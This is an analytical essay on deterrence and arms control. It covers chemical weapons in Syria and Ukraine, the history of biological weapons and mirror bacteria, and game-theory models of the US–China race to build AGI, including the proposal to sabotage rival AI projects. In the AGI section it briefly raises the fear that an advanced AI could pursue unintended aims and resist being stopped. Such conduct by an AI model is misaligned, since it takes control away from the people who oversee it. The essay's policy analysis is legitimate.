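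Syria's government used gas against rebels and civilians. A sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people in August 2013. To avoid threatened US airstrikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to hand over its stocks, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, concluded in January 2026 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. This was the seventh incident its investigators had examined, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

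Syria's later attacks were mostly much smaller than Ghouta, and many used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base after a sarin attack in 2017, but most of the smaller attacks brought no military response. Syria usually avoided retaliation by keeping most of its attacks small, much as Kashmir's raiders could expect to stay below the point at which India would risk nuclear war.

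### The ban and the missing stockpiles

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, but not its possession, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also prohibits production and requires members to destroy their stocks. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared weapon, in Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone.

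The United States and Russia had owned most of the chemical weapons given up under the ban, and both kept thousands of nuclear warheads. They would probably not have given up gas so readily if it had added much to their security. The ban was easier to agree on because the strongest states could do without gas.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. It listed 27 production sites, and the OPCW verified that all of them had been put out of use. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look further. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 other places that may have been involved, and reports that a team had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that May. Some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).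 By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Seventy-five cylinders disappeared from a military base before inspectors arrived, and officials said a scrapyard had destroyed them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a fully accurate list, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

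If inspectors could miss so much in one country for over ten years, other governments may be hiding stocks too. Small hidden stocks are less alarming than hidden nuclear warheads would be, because a few dozen gas bombs can't destroy a country.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, partly because a soldier in a gas cloud can't tell whether the gas is lethal. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons*, Russian drones in Ukraine drop gas grenades into dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them. Planners in 1915 intended gas for much the same purpose.

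There is strong evidence that Russia has used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. OPCW laboratories have repeatedly found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil from the front, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Ukraine's own investigation of a September 2024 attack, published in November 2026, was the first to tie the gas to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). It relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication, while the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). In 2023 a Russian battalion commander said he had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The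 use of Riot Control Agents*.

There is less evidence that deadlier agents have been used. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and the Kremlin denied it. Russia says Ukraine used it in January and April 2026, according to the Russian outlet Vesti. The OPCW has confirmed only the tear gas CS in its published reports from its visits to Ukraine.

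Ukraine counts about 14,000 gas incidents since 2022, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. That number equals about half of 1 per cent of the Ukrainian casualties that CSIS estimates. Gas has made the war somewhat worse without changing its course. Each side could answer tear gas with tear gas at so little expense that the threat of retaliation deters neither.

### Taboo or cost

The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that costs and benefits can't fully explain the restraint. People condemned many new weapons as barbaric, including the submarine, and then got used to them. Gas kept its stigma, which Price traces partly to the 1899 declaration that singled it out before any army had an effective version. He also notes that the threat of retaliation didn't stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, which weakens the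 deterrence explanation.

One answer is that air forces believed bombing might win the war, while few generals believed this of gas after 1918. The threat of retaliation more easily deters a government from using a weapon it doesn't much want to use. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the strongest armies gave up gas because it does little against well-equipped troops who keep moving, and high explosive works better. He questions the explanation he learned at school, that nations became too moral to use gas. He argues that weaker armies fighting static, poorly protected opponents still find it useful, a pattern that Iraq and Syria fit well.

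The legal record also counts against the idea of a taboo, because ratifying the Geneva Protocol was a poor guide to which countries would obey it. Italy ratified it in 1928 and used gas in Ethiopia seven years later. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, but did not use lethal gas in the Second World War, Korea or Vietnam, though it used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam.

Other countries' reactions are better evidence for Price's argument. Before the Ghouta attack, Syria's war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all of them by means other than gas, and the United States had not bombed the government. It came close to doing so after the gas attack at Ghouta killed hundreds. Governments accused of using gas also almost always deny it, as Assad's did and the Kremlin does, although both openly used artillery that killed far more people.

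The stigma therefore seems real, but it works largely by exposing those who use chemical weapons to sanctions, isolation or the threat of bombing. These penalties depend on other governments being willing to impose them. The OPCW can't investigate on its own initiative. Its director-general said so in March 2026 about allegations from Sudan's civil war, adding that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more there.

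## Biological weapons, from Nixon's renunciation to mirror life

Biological weapons spread microbes that cause disease, or toxins that living things produce. Soldiers gassed with chlorine soon know they have been attacked, and usually by whom. People infected by a germ weapon may feel well for days, and doctors may then mistake the illness for a natural outbreak. Victims of biological weapons may never find out who attacked them, and some of the microbes can spread back to the country that released them.

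### Why germs make a poor deterrent

In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the record of a closed Senate hearing in April 1969, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explained that germs act too slowly to be useful for disarming an enemy. Senator William Fulbright asked whether the Russians could send anthrax over New York instead of building missiles for a first strike. Meselson thought that would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear attack. Days would pass between the first sign of trouble and the first deaths, and the germs would not damage any American missiles, so the United States could fire all of them in the meantime.

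Another senator, Stuart Symington, asked how anyone would know who had done it. Meselson answered that an attacker could not rely on that doubt, because the United States might know or simply assume. He conceded that smaller attacks were more realistic. Symington had mentioned an attack on crops, after which the two sides might argue about who was responsible.

The condition pG − c > (q − r)D supports both men, because weak evidence of who attacked protects the attacker far better after a small attack than after a large one. Suppose the victim identifies the attacker with probability a, and always retaliates when it does, so that q equals a. An attack that would otherwise gain 40, on a nuclear power able to inflict a loss of 4,000, stops being worthwhile once a passes 1 per cent. A small attack that would otherwise gain 4, on a victim able to inflict a loss of 10, remains worthwhile until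 a passes 40 per cent.

A victim that "might assume" who attacked it can also be wrong. If a state faces a 30 per cent chance of retaliation when it attacks and a 20 per cent chance when someone else does, holding back lowers its risk by only ten points. In the condition, r is then no longer zero, and the threat of retaliation loses two-thirds of its deterrent effect.

Investigators can take years to trace a biological attack to its source. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) cites an early finding that the powder was almost indistinguishable from what the US military had once made. In 2008 the FBI named an American army scientist, Bruce Ivins, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific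 evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. These investigators could search any American laboratory, which they could not do in a hostile country.

A deterrent also has to be visible, and germs lose much of their power when the enemy knows about them. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist on biological weapons, argues this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The myth of biological weapons as the poor man's atomic bomb* (2015). The superpowers could display their missiles because seeing a missile does not help anyone survive it. But a government that learns which germs its rival has can stock the right vaccines and drugs. Suppose a surprise attack would do 400 units of damage and an expected one 40. Because hidden germs deter nobody, a state that wants to deter its rival has to reveal them, and can then threaten only 40.

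Koblentz adds that secrecy is a weak way to protect a stockpile, because a single defector can reveal it. Submarines, by contrast, stay safe even though everyone knows they exist.

Biological weapons also depend on the weather. In the same debate, which included Baum's *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, the medical historian Martin Furmanski pointed out that small changes in conditions can reduce the effect of a germ attack by several orders of magnitude. An attacker can wait for good weather, but a country that has just been attacked has to reply when it can. Germs therefore suit a surprise attack much better than retaliation. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model of rival arsenals, such weapons strengthen the motive to strike first.

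Contagious germs could also harm the attacker, because travellers would carry the disease home whether or not anyone retaliated. A government could vaccinate its own people beforehand, but such a campaign would be hard to hide. The United States needed three months to vaccinate 40 million people against swine flu in 1976. According to Meselson, military planners considered only diseases they believed could not pass from person to person. Even those can ruin the land an attacker hopes to take. British anthrax tests in 1942 left the Scottish island of Gruinard uninhabitable for 48 years.

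### Why Nixon gave them up

By 1969 the American programme was 27 years old and had cost about $700 million. In April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons. The year before, a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended giving up offensive germ warfare and destroying the stocks. Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

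On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced germ warfare, citing its "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The public explanation was blowback, but the private reasoning was largely about nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." On that view germ weapons could not do more to deter an attack on the United States, because nuclear retaliation would already ruin the attacker.

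Kissinger's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), fits this reading. It kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, but it kept no germ weapons as a deterrent and limited the biological programme to defensive research.

Cheap biological weapons would also have helped America's weaker rivals. Meselson told the senators that germ weapons offered advantages to poor and small countries without nuclear weapons, "but not for nuclear powers". Senator Clifford Case suggested that such a country might use them to deter a first strike, and Meselson agreed. In 1969 the United States could threaten almost any country with ruin, and only one or two could threaten it in return. If germ weapons had given dozens more countries that ability, q would have been higher for the United States every time it considered using force. The United States therefore had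 a selfish as well as a humane reason to want a ban.

Domestic politics played a part. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the next day on the renunciation and other achievements that Nixon believed his predecessor could not have managed. Nixon thought the briefing would give the liberals on his staff something to think about. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

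Historians disagree about how much Nixon gave up. *Biological warfare*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied why such programmes fail, argues that the American one never produced a weapon that met military requirements. Furmanski says that the Chemical Corps, which made the weapons, was the only branch of the armed forces that wanted them. Laird favoured keeping only defensive research, which suggests that the Pentagon's leadership did not think it was losing much.

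The United States did not carry out the decision completely. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept a small stock, including anthrax and smallpox, in violation of Nixon's order. Kissinger's memorandum had also allowed research into the offensive aspects of germ warfare where defence required it, and a foreign government could not easily tell whether such research was defensive.

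### What the Soviet Union hoped to gain

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and became one of the three countries that keep the treaty documents, but its leaders then secretly broke the agreement and expanded their research, as David Hoffman recounts in a book passage quoted in *Dead Hand* (vipulmb, 2012).

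Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. A retired American general, J. H. Rothschild, had written in 1964 that spreading germs over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe. The CIA's hidden stock must have seemed to confirm Soviet doubts when it came to light.

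Fear alone doesn't explain the scale of the Soviet programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts its spending at about $35 billion over its last 20 years, roughly 50 times what the Americans had spent in 27 years, without adjusting for inflation. Participants later said that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible. The scientists hoped to create germs for which the enemy had no vaccine or treatment. Koblentz thinks these defences make biological weapons unreliable. The programme also brought money and prestige to Soviet biology, which Stalin's government had badly damaged.

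Secrecy made sense if the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons rather than deter attacks with them. A country whose rivals had given up their programmes would have an advantage in a surprise attack, and without inspections it ran little risk of exposure. Alibek said that planners intended contagious diseases such as smallpox for distant targets like American cities, because an epidemic there was less likely to reach Soviet troops. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, could not establish how commanders meant to use most of these weapons. Any attack on the United States large enough to matter risked nuclear retaliation, so biological weapons seem to have offered little extra advantage except in a war that had already gone nuclear.

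The Soviet programme failed to meet its own aims. About 20 years of work on new agents never got past development. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet military considered germs unreliable and worried about infecting its own troops.

The programme killed at least 66 Soviet citizens in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but he later led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

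Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying it would not reliably catch cheats and might expose defensive work and commercial secrets. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Checking compliance will remain difficult whatever the method, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory.

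### Baum's winter-safe deterrent

The risk of nuclear winter gave Seth Baum a reason to reconsider biological weapons. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015), he proposed limiting the world to about 50 nuclear weapons. He chose a low number because, he acknowledged, nobody knows how many the world could fire without risking the permanent collapse of civilisation. Pearce and Denkenberger later asked instead how many warheads a country could fire without ruining itself.

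Baum expected nuclear-armed states to refuse such a limit unless they could still deter attack. He therefore looked for weapons that an enemy would know about, that would survive a first strike and get past defences, and that would do only local damage. He thought high-altitude nuclear explosions, which disable electrical equipment without burning cities, were a promising way to threaten infrastructure. To threaten populations, he suggested neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, and non-contagious biological agents such as anthrax. He ruled out contagious agents because they could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear winter.

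Baum listed many drawbacks. Masks and vaccines would favour surprise attacks over retaliation, an attacker might stay anonymous, and more countries would probably want the weapons. Governments might also use weapons more often if they were less destructive. Replacing hydrogen bombs with something milder lowers D in the condition, so more wars become worth starting. Baum accepted this, arguing that humanity would do better with frequent small wars than with a small chance of one from which it never recovers. He added that this would be little comfort to the people who died in them.

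Biosecurity specialists objected strongly. Besides the technical problems, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out that the convention bans all biological weapons, including those that don't spread. She also asked why North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons if stronger states were acquiring biological weapons. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, argued that the ban makes the United States safer because most countries could develop such weapons if it collapsed. Furmanski asked how anyone would test the weapons. The American programme had infected volunteers, but only with diseases that doctors could reliably cure, so its tests revealed little about how a lethal weapon would perform. He also thought that a nuclear power attacked with germs might retaliate with nuclear weapons, which could cause the nuclear winter that Baum wanted to prevent.

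Baum replied that his paper was preliminary and that he had told governments not to act on it without much more study. He had proposed a mixture of weapons, not simply replacing hydrogen bombs with anthrax. If he had to choose, he would accept damage to the treaties to avoid a global catastrophe, unless the damage could itself cause one. He also asked whether better biotechnology might make germs more dependable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought not, because living things mutate and remain hard to control. Koblentz added that the same advances would improve vaccines and detection.

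Baum noticed that his critics seemed to contradict each other. Gronvall had said most countries could make these weapons, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had described a series of failed programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the main obstacle is skill, which takes years to acquire and fades without practice. She thought the convention helped by letting that skill fade, and by forcing cheats to work in secret, which makes it harder for their scientists to cooperate.

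The critics' other two claims, that germs are unreliable and that they are extremely dangerous, are also compatible. A weapon with a one in ten chance of killing a million people has an expected death toll of 100,000, but it would make a poor deterrent because the enemy might gamble that it would fail. Baum later wrote on his *Debate Page* that the discussion had given him several reasons to think non-contagious biological weapons "not so promising after all".

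### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed molecules and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

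The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought making one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. Several had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the effort. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they are safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They did not ask for a ban on making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

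A state that released such an organism would destroy its own farms and forests along with whatever it hoped to win. Drugs might protect some of its people, but no government could treat every wild plant and animal in its territory. If the warning is right, no military aim could justify using mirror bacteria. A government would still have to believe the warning to be deterred, and American war planners long left nuclear winter out of their calculations.

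Most of the response so far has come from scientists. In February 2025, 50 years after the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, participants in a new meeting at the same California site said nobody should create mirror life. Researchers met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. In January 2026 the experts who set the Doomsday Clock, an annual symbolic warning about global dangers, noted that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

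The main disagreement is over how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror molecules, has argued that a distant danger does not justify halting his field. A ban on only the final step would be easy to agree on, since hardly anyone wants to take it, but it would apply only after most of the difficult work was done.

The Biological Weapons Convention applies to microbes "whatever their origin or method of production", so making a mirror bacterium as a weapon would violate it. But a laboratory that made one out of curiosity, or in the hope of developing a new medicine, could claim a peaceful purpose, which the convention allows.

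### People whom blowback does not restrain

The loss D is much smaller for someone willing to die, and it becomes a gain for someone who wants the catastrophe. Gronvall makes the related point that retaliation can't deter terrorists "with no return address".

Few groups have wanted destruction on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader predicted an apocalypse, spent about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even Aum's leader taught that his followers would survive the end of the world, so a weapon certain to kill them too might have deterred him.

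The record is reassuring partly because so few people have had the skill to make a catastrophic organism. If one in 100,000 of those with the skill wanted to release such an organism, a group of 1,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one who did, and a group of a million would include about ten. Fukuyama asks in Stanford Magazine whether weapons of mass destruction will become equalisers, as the horse once was, since only advanced societies can develop them but others may later acquire and use them. His comparison fits germs better than hydrogen bombs, which need rare materials and large factories.

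Accidents are even harder to deter, because nobody decides to have one. Workers at Sverdlovsk released anthrax in their own city, though they had every reason to avoid it. An influenza strain that returned in 1977 after a 20-year absence was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If 20 laboratories work with an organism that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting it escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape over 50 years is 63 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 39 per cent.

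A government that fears a germ attack has good reason to open more laboratories to develop vaccines and ways of detecting an outbreak. Each laboratory trains more people and adds another place from which a microbe can escape. Kissinger's memorandum of 1969 allowed defensive research to continue. By the FBI's account, the man who posted the anthrax letters in 2001 had spent his career doing such research at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where Nixon had announced the end of the weapons programme.

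## A race in which everyone bears the catastrophe

A contagious germ that escaped from a laboratory could spread to every country, including those that had closed their own laboratories. The race to build advanced artificial intelligence may pose a similar risk. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Many researchers fear that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Everyone would then suffer, whichever country had built it.

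### Why the size of the disaster drops out

David Tan, a finance scholar, compares this race directly with a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). In his model, I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of success, V is the prize and D is the size of the disaster if the attempt fails.

In the nuclear case, success means destroying the enemy's weapons before it can fire them. A first strike is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average, and holding back is worth zero, because a country that doesn't attack survives. The strike therefore pays only if the prize is larger than

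(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If acting brings a certain loss of 10 and has an even chance of success, and failure brings a disaster of 100, the prize has to exceed 120 for acting to be worthwhile. A disaster of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,020, so a worse disaster discourages action, as in ordinary deterrence.

In the race, success means building an AGI that does what its makers want, and failure means building one that nobody can control. The side that goes first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, as before. But the side that waits now also suffers D if its rival's system fails. If the winner takes the whole prize, waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both choices, so going first is better whenever the prize exceeds I/π. With the same figures, that threshold is 20 whether D is 100 or 1,000. In the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, the risk from holding back, r, now equals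 q.

Going first can be better than going second and still lead to an expected loss. If the prize and the disaster are both 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 50. Each side would race to avoid the larger loss, though neither would lose anything if both stayed out. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 when the disaster is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when the disaster is 1,000, so a worse disaster widens the region by raising its upper limit. Tan reaches the same conclusion but makes a sign error. The paper subtracts the upper limit from the lower one and reports that the result grows with the size of the disaster, when it actually becomes more negative. Swapping the two limits corrects the error.

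A worse disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a country gives its own engineers a 60 per cent chance of success and its rival's 40 per cent. By its own estimate, going first cuts the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, which is worth 200 if D is 1,000, so it would go ahead even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified building advanced AI with some version of this argument, though they can't all be the safest. By the same arithmetic, a country that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to hold back. With the two percentages reversed, it would need a prize of more than 525 to go ahead.

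### What has to be true for D to cancel

Tan assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead. If the rival might hold back too, a country that holds back might avoid the disaster, so D affects its choice again. The table keeps I at 10 and π at one half.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead anyway | Prize that triggers the race, D = 100 | Prize that triggers the race, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
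| 99% | 21 | 30 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

D cancels exactly only in the top row. In every other row the trigger rises with D, so a large enough disaster would still deter. Tan's defence is that he is describing a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. He also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. That follows in the top row, but an accident might slow the race if it convinced each government that the other had been frightened too.

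He also assumes that a country gains no safety by waiting. Yet in his formula, the chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research. If a given period of research gives a 50 per cent chance, twice as long gives 75 per cent. If success is worth 1,000 and disaster costs 1,000, going ahead now is worth −10 and going ahead after the longer period is worth 490. A country that waits alone never gets that gain, because its rival builds the system in the meantime. This assumption seems too strict, since a country that slows down can publish what it learns about safety, and a rival that wants to survive has good reason to use it.

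If the loser keeps a share S of the prize, the trigger becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). It rises to 25 if the loser keeps a tenth and to 40 if it keeps a quarter, and at an equal split neither country has a reason to be first. Tan therefore recommends treaties that share the gains. He calculates how large the loser's share must be for the race to start only when it benefits the two countries together. With these figures, the share is 45 per cent for a disaster of 100 and 49.5 per cent for one of 1,000. A government that expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to sign away nearly half the gains, and nobody could make it share them once it had won.

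The loser of the race may keep a lot even without a treaty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's doubt that even a superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear forces. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that countries that lose the race could pull ahead later if they withstood the disruption from AI better. That difference in resilience would also make the harm unequal, and D cancels completely only when both sides suffer it equally. Rendall and colleagues think it very hard to predict what a superintelligent AI could do. But a loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent would keep its independence, which is most of what Tan expects it to lose.

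### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, reached a more hopeful result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates. A careful country still has a chance x, less than a half, of beating one that accelerates.

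A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country will accelerate if that gain is more than the shared cost, c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the gain is 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is below 24 and when it is above.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
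| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| It is careful, its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the cost is 40, a country whose rival is careful does best to be careful too, so mutual restraint is stable.

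Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 20 by joining in and −4 by staying careful. The rival has already brought the shared loss on both countries, so that loss doesn't affect the choice, as in Tan's model. The two models give the same result for a race in progress but differ on whether governments can still return to mutual restraint, which Abraham and colleagues think would require reliable ways for each to check on the other.

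Both models also leave out the extra danger a second racer might add. If the harm were 40 when one country accelerated but 70 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would lose 10 by joining in and 4 by staying careful, so racing would no longer be stable.

In a longer version of the RAND game, the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait, and AGI may arrive in any round. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, restraint lasts if careful development earns a country about 1.6 more each round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be 14. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why the careful country would earn more in the meantime, unless accidents or mistrust drove away the hasty country's customers.

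Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find cases in which a country should pause even though its rival is racing. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Pausing slows a country down, but by their formulas a country that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning when the sides are evenly matched and technical uncertainty is low. Its pause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent.

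That small reduction is worth having if the catastrophe is bad enough. A mutual pause is stable once the catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and a country should pause alone once that ratio passes 8.9. A government that believed failure meant extinction would surely put the ratio above nine. Restraint is much harder for a country that is behind. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both countries made the same choice, the leader should pause alone at a ratio of about 1.4, but the other country should do so only at about 16. All these figures depend on the 15 per cent, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers.

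### Weapons in space, autonomous weapons and synthetic biology

Tan thinks his result applies to any race with a concentrated prize and a shared disaster, and he suggests autonomous weapons, weapons in space and research on dangerous microbes as examples. None of them fits as well as AGI does.

Autonomous weapons fit this kind of race least well. A drone swarm that went wrong would mostly harm the armies and towns near it, and rivals can copy a successful design, as they copied poison gas. The exception would be a system with authority to launch nuclear weapons, because its failure could ruin everyone.

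Weapons in space fit this pattern only in part. Debris from destroyed satellites could make some orbits unusable for every country, but the country with the most satellites would lose the most, so it has its own reason to hold back. Being first to put weapons in orbit also seems unlikely to settle the contest for good.

Synthetic biology could cause a disaster shared by everyone, but it lacks a prize worth racing for. The United States gave up germ weapons partly because it expected little from them, and no country would gain anything by being first to make a mirror bacterium. In Tan's formula, the race doesn't start if the prize is below I/π, however large D is.

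### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If a country races because it expects its rival to finish, one remedy is to make sure that neither can. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Each power would threaten to wreck any project that seemed about to give its rival sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The threatened attacks would start with covert sabotage, then move to cyberattacks, with the bombing of data centres only as a last resort.

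Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the threat is practical. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. In the table of triggers, halving the rival's chance of finishing, from 100 to 50 per cent, would raise the trigger for a disaster of 1,000 from 20 to 520.

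The threat works much less well as a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival wreck it. If a project costs 10 and has an even chance of winning 1,000, then, leaving the catastrophe aside, it is worth trying until the chance of sabotage reaches 98 per cent. The country risks only its project, whereas a nuclear attacker risks its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and so move more slowly. They add that hardening data centres and refusing all inspection would confirm a country's hostile intentions, but a country might do both to guard against thieves.

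A government can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows the project exists. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres is not enough to track a rival's progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built far more cheaply than American ones, and senior American officials professed surprise. Arnold also points out that the spying needed to watch a rival can be used to steal its methods, which would speed up the race.

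False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when it is and 10 per cent of the years when it isn't. Fewer than one alarm in six would be real, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack harmless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inspections and other ways of checking on data centres, and expect the fear of sabotage to push governments into accepting them.

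Red lines for AI are unclear. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves by degrees. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar criticism in *Refining MAIM* and doubts that governments could monitor any line they drew. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line where AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that a line doesn't have to be exact, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive. But the damage from such a cyberattack would be obvious, whereas an outsider would struggle to tell when humans were no longer involved in AI research, since AI agents already do much of the programming at AI companies.

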